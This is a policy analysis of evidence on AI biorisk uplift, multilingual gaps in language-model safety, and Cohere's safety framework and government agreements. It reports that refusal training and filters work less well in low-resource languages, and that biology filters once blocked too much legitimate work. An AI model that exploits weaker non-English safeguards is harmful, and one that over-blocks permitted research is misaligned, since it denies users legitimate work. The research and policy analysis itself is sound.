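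So a lack of hands-on skill probably stopped fewer people than the first analysis implied. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who got the computer step right may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, even if novices' hands-on skill were no better.

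### Stronger safeguards

AI companies acted before this evidence was available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They included better security against theft of the model and classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. Peppin and colleagues had wanted better evidence of the risk before policymakers based rules on it, whereas Anthropic chose to keep its protections in place until the evidence improved.

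Companies then became more worried. By February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI had described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but was not certain.

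The September judgement is hard to reconcile with calling AI biorisk merely a future risk, at least for models this capable. But it is a company's judgement about its own product, and it depends partly on where the company sets its threshold. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, graders estimated that expert teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next threshold, but asked what result would have shown that it had. Peppin's paper had called for clearer tests two years earlier, and that recommendation remains sound.

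In August 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block riskier kinds of research. Under the arrangement described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the public gets a model with strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

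In September, Anthropic also said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026) explained in *Anthropic report* that there were five cases. This doesn't prove that anyone intended an attack, let alone carried one out, but these were trained people using a general-purpose model. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, and the trials with novices can't measure how much AI helps experts.

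### Biological tools and general-purpose models

The recommendation to concentrate on specialised biological models now looks too narrow. In 2025, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, Transformer reported. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that people will increasingly ask AI agents questions in ordinary language and let them run the specialised tools and explain the results. Peppin and colleagues had thanked Moulange for comments on their paper. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Moulange argued that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biology.

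Tests of general-purpose models have moved in this direction. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model has to invent methods for predicting properties of proteins and other molecules, work that the paper had treated as a job for biological tools. Another test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. In 2024 Peppin and his co-authors had found no public experiments on AI running automated laboratories. The Sequitur test begins to fill that gap, although a simulation leaves out many of the practical difficulties on which their argument relied.

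The specialised tools still need attention. Most are open source, so nobody can withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Transformer cited research by RAND and Moulange's think tank which found that the tools with more potential for misuse were no less openly available than the others.

Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) agreed with Peppin and colleagues that credible baselines for uplift are hard to set. But they thought governments and companies could reduce the risk now by combining safeguards on AI models with checks in the biological supply chain, monitoring, and preparation for outbreaks. This is a whole-chain approach, as the paper recommended, but it doesn't require anyone to determine the size of the uplift first.

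## Policy papers on AI safety across languages, and Cohere's positions

In June 2024 Cohere's research lab, Cohere Labs, published *The AI Language Gap*, a primer for policymakers on the difference in AI performance and safety between a few dominant languages and the rest. The primer lists no individual authors, so it is unclear whether Peppin worked on it.

Peppin is the first named author of the next two papers. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) concentrated on safety. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, May 2025) combined the two subjects. All 16 of its authors worked at Cohere or its lab, and five, including Peppin, share first authorship.

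All three papers argue that because developers build and test language models mostly in English, the models and their safeguards work less well in other languages. This mainly affects speakers of those languages, but weak safeguards in one language can also harm many people who don't speak it.

### How the gap forms and widens

The first cause is a shortage of text. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but easily available data covers only about 1,500 of them, and much of it is too poor for training. A language's share of the data also doesn't match its share of speakers. By the World Bank's figures, 19% of people speak English, but English accounts for 45% of web addresses and 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

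The second is computing power. Researchers in parts of Africa and Southeast Asia struggle to afford even to test existing models, let alone train new ones. The languages spoken there often have little data too, a combination that Orevaoghene Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker called the "low-resource double bind" in 2021.

The data also has to come from people, and some volunteers on the lab's Aya project had trouble contributing. Power cuts ended some of their video calls early, and a group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar. About 46% of users reached the project's data collection site through a mobile browser, so a tool that only worked well on a desktop would have excluded many of them.

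Users can also pay more for a worse service. Companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, and ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in some non-Latin scripts.

English also shapes how developers measure progress. In a 2025 paper, the lab reported that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, required knowledge of a particular culture, and that 84.9% of the questions about geography concerned North America or Europe. In *Translating Safety*, Peppin and colleagues made the stronger claim that the 28% required knowledge of Western culture. If a developer translates such a test into Yoruba, the score partly reflects how much the model knows about America.

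Peppin and colleagues argued that synthetic data, text that one model produces to train another, would widen the gap. A model that writes English well but Burmese poorly can supply plenty of good training data only in English. Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers. A model that knows little Burmese grades Burmese answers unreliably, so developers may not know whether the next model has improved.

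That prediction is plausible, but the paper has no measurements over time to test it. The trade publication CMOtech UK reported on research into how well leading models generate synthetic data in different languages, which found that the gap between English and lower-resource languages had narrowed significantly in the latest models. One trade-press report is weak evidence, but it concerns the step on which the predicted cycle depends.

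Aya also relied heavily on synthetic and translated data. Its collection had 513 million prompts and answers in 114 languages, while its human-curated dataset had just over 200,000 examples in 65 languages. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the extra volume in rare languages was worth the loss of quality. So synthetic data could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether anyone produces it for the languages that lack data.

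### Why safeguards weaken outside English

A language model learns from examples to refuse harmful requests. If nearly all the examples are in English, what it learns often transfers only partly to other languages. The filters that companies place around a model can have the same weakness. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the models and how much from the filters, and therefore recommends testing them separately.

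Peppin and colleagues cited tests by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave harmful and irrelevant answers more often in languages with fewer resources. They also cited evidence of gender stereotypes in translations into Bengali and Turkish. Someone with an innocent question could therefore get a harmful answer without knowing that an English speaker would have got a better one.

A single safety score can hide all this. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, took another team's harmlessness scores for chatbots in ten languages and picked out each chatbot's lowest score. Higher scores are better:

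| Model | English | Average of ten languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 |

Testing only in English would have made Vicuna look safer than PaLM-2. These models are from 2022 and 2023, so their scores can't be used to judge current models.

### Evidence for the remedies

The lab trained Aya 101, its model for 101 languages, to refuse harmful requests. Researchers had a "teacher" model write safe replies to harmful prompts from earlier publications. They used automatic translation to extend the material to 101 languages, then trained Aya 101 on the prompts and replies. By human experts' assessment, this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89%.

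The reductions are relative. If half of a model's answers had been harmful before, between 5.5% and 11% would still be harmful afterwards.

The training also made Aya 101's answers worse in general. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged this in *Translating Safety* and called such trade-offs "not uncommon". In the 2025 paper they repeated the 78–89% figure but did not mention the loss of quality, and they listed the method among several that reduced harm "while maintaining output quality". A policymaker who read only the later paper would get too favourable a view of the method.

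Later experiments suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. The lab paid native speakers of eight languages to write test prompts and label each harm as global (recognised as harmful worldwide) or local (dependent on a particular culture or history). Training on this data with two common methods significantly reduced harmful answers while maintaining general performance. Training on local harms also helped with global ones, which gives some support to the idea that covering more cultures makes a model safer for everyone.

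In another experiment, the researchers merged several specialised models into one. This generally improved both safety and performance more than training a single model on a mixture of data. Merging also takes much less computing power than further training, which matters to groups that have little of it.

The lab also built better tests. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages and marks which questions depend on local knowledge. Another test, INCLUDE, has 197,243 questions from local exams and professional certificates in 44 languages. On INCLUDE, OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on global history than regional history, a difference that a translated American test could easily miss.

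### Data, disclosure and funding

The recommendations became more specific over time. The 2024 primer mainly asked governments to put resources into multilingual research, support new datasets and encourage people to share knowledge. By May 2025, Peppin and colleagues were recommending that:

- Governments support free, open test sets, including translated ones that allow comparisons between languages and local ones that reflect how people actually live. They should also fund long-term data work in endangered languages.
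- Developers disclose which languages each model covers, and researchers check whether published safety work covers those languages too.
- Funders pay for research in languages other than English and give safety researchers more computing power, especially where it is scarce.

Disclosure is the easiest of these and could be the most useful. A list of supported languages isn't enough, though, because people also use models in languages the developer never claimed to support. Peppin and colleagues gave Mistral's models as an example. In their summary, they also ask developers to report performance in each language, but they leave this out of the conclusion. The fuller request is better, because a buyer needs to know how well a model works in a language as well as whether the developer lists that language.

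Yong and colleagues looked at highly ranked models with published system reports and found 20 with wide multilingual support. Only five of these had reports that described multilingual safety training and testing.

Cohere sells multilingual models and could gain from disclosure rules, so outside evidence matters here too.

### Outside evidence

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) at NASK, a Polish national research institute, reviewed 43 studies and found that models were typically safer in English. The studies they cited for this came mostly from outside Cohere, so the basic claim doesn't depend on the company's own work.

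There is less independent evidence for the remedies. Only 11 of the 43 studies proposed any, and two of the five that the reviewers cited for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) came from Cohere's lab. The reviewers also found that small models tuned for one language were often safer than larger multilingual ones. If that holds for newer systems, some communities may be better off with their own model than with a large shared one like Aya.

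The survey by Yong and colleagues is less independent, as three of its five authors worked at Cohere Labs. They examined nearly 300 papers from language technology conferences and workshops, about 28% of which were not about safety. English-only safety papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while those on other languages or several languages rose from 1 to 35. The gap in the number of papers did widen, as the survey concluded, but the share that went beyond English also rose, from 14% to 23%.

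The Frontier Model Forum's brief supports much of the diagnosis in Peppin's papers, though it doesn't cite them. It reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages, warns against simply translating English tests, and recommends reporting results by language instead of as a single average. It also describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that used more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. Automated graders disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, which supports the concern about unreliable graders. But one of the two largest disagreements was in Japanese, which has plenty of data, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

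The forum is more practical about language coverage than Peppin and colleagues. It suggests full testing for a set of high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard for those with few resources. No company can test 7,000 languages in depth, and this approach at least makes companies decide which ones to test first.

The forum was concerned with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and it did not adopt the argument that such risks are too speculative to test. It wanted developers to measure uplift against what a person could find by searching the web in the same language. The 2024 biorisk paper had called for the same kind of comparison, but not separately for each language.

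Peppin and colleagues had complained that none of the main international safety efforts gave languages a prominent place. That had begun to change by February 2026, when the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* (2026), Schlaepfer urged the United Nations to take up the issue that July.

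### Cohere's safety framework

Cohere published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, partly to fulfil commitments it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, included it in a comparison of such policies. Many of these policies require a company to add protections or hold back a model if it crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

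Cohere (2025), by contrast, announced the framework with the words "We are not focused on speculative risks", and promised to concentrate on problems that businesses and governments face today. In the framework, Cohere (2025) rated some of these problems by likelihood and severity. It rated both as high for a model whose CV summaries lead an employer to discriminate, and as medium to high for insecure code. Cohere thought malware and child sexual abuse material would do very serious harm but were unlikely to come from its business customers, because employers control how staff use their systems.

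This is a sensible way to assess a tool inside a bank. It applies less well to the Aya models, which anyone can download and use outside an employer's controls. Cohere also can't see how customers use its models in fully private deployments, so it relies on those customers to monitor misuse.

The framework sets no thresholds for catastrophic risks. Cohere argued that research on these risks was immature, and that studies of biorisk didn't systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere's argument resembles that of the biorisk paper from two months earlier but overstates it, since three of that paper's four main studies had made the comparison.

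Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show no significant regressions from the previous version. The chief scientist makes the final decision. A rule like this works for familiar faults, such as biased text, but it can miss new dangers. For example, a model that becomes able to help with a cyberattack has not regressed on any older test, and may do better on most of them.

The approach scored badly in an outside assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judged 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the top score with only 34%. The criteria concern catastrophic risk, so a company that sets this risk aside will score low. Whether Cohere was right to do so depends mainly on what its models can do, and its framework has no threshold at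 which the company would reconsider.

Under the framework, Cohere also tests models in the languages its customers do business in, and counts it as a harm if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones. But a language with few business customers could still get little testing, a common problem for low-resource languages.

The framework doesn't name Peppin. Cohere thanked researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and at the Ada Lovelace Institute, Peppin's former employer, for their comments.

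Cohere's *Building trust in AI* (December 2025) presents the company's governance policies as the guide to how it develops models and how people should use them. For everyday business risks, a related Cohere guide for businesses (2025) recommends stricter review of higher-risk uses and human checks on high-stakes outputs. In May 2026, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, described Cohere as "a very low drama company", according to The Star's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026).

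### Government agreements and lobbying

In June 2025, Cohere and the British government signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, which covers public services, training and recruitment, AI security and defence. Civil servants may try Cohere's tools, and Cohere promised to give government research fellows access to its latest models.

The part on security goes a little beyond the framework by mentioning possible joint research with the UK's AI Security Institute on "evolving model capabilities and risks" and on safeguards for advanced AI. But the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and much of it describes what the two sides "may" or "could" do. The agreement doesn't name Peppin. Cohere signed a memorandum with Canada that August about building the country's AI industry and the government's own AI services, according to the Government of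 Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

These agreements give Cohere a chance to win customers and influence policy. In its statement to the US Senate, Cohere asked for sector-specific rules and wider government use of AI. It also said it was the only developer of large language models to have signed both the White House's updated voluntary commitments and Canada's voluntary code. Sector-specific rules would suit a company that sells to banks and hospitals, which already have regulators, but they could fail to cover dangers that come from a model's general abilities.

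Cohere has also supported some wider rules. In July 2025, it announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes duties on systemic risks for developers of the most capable models (Cohere, 2025). A year later, it was among the first to sign the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content (Cohere, 2026).
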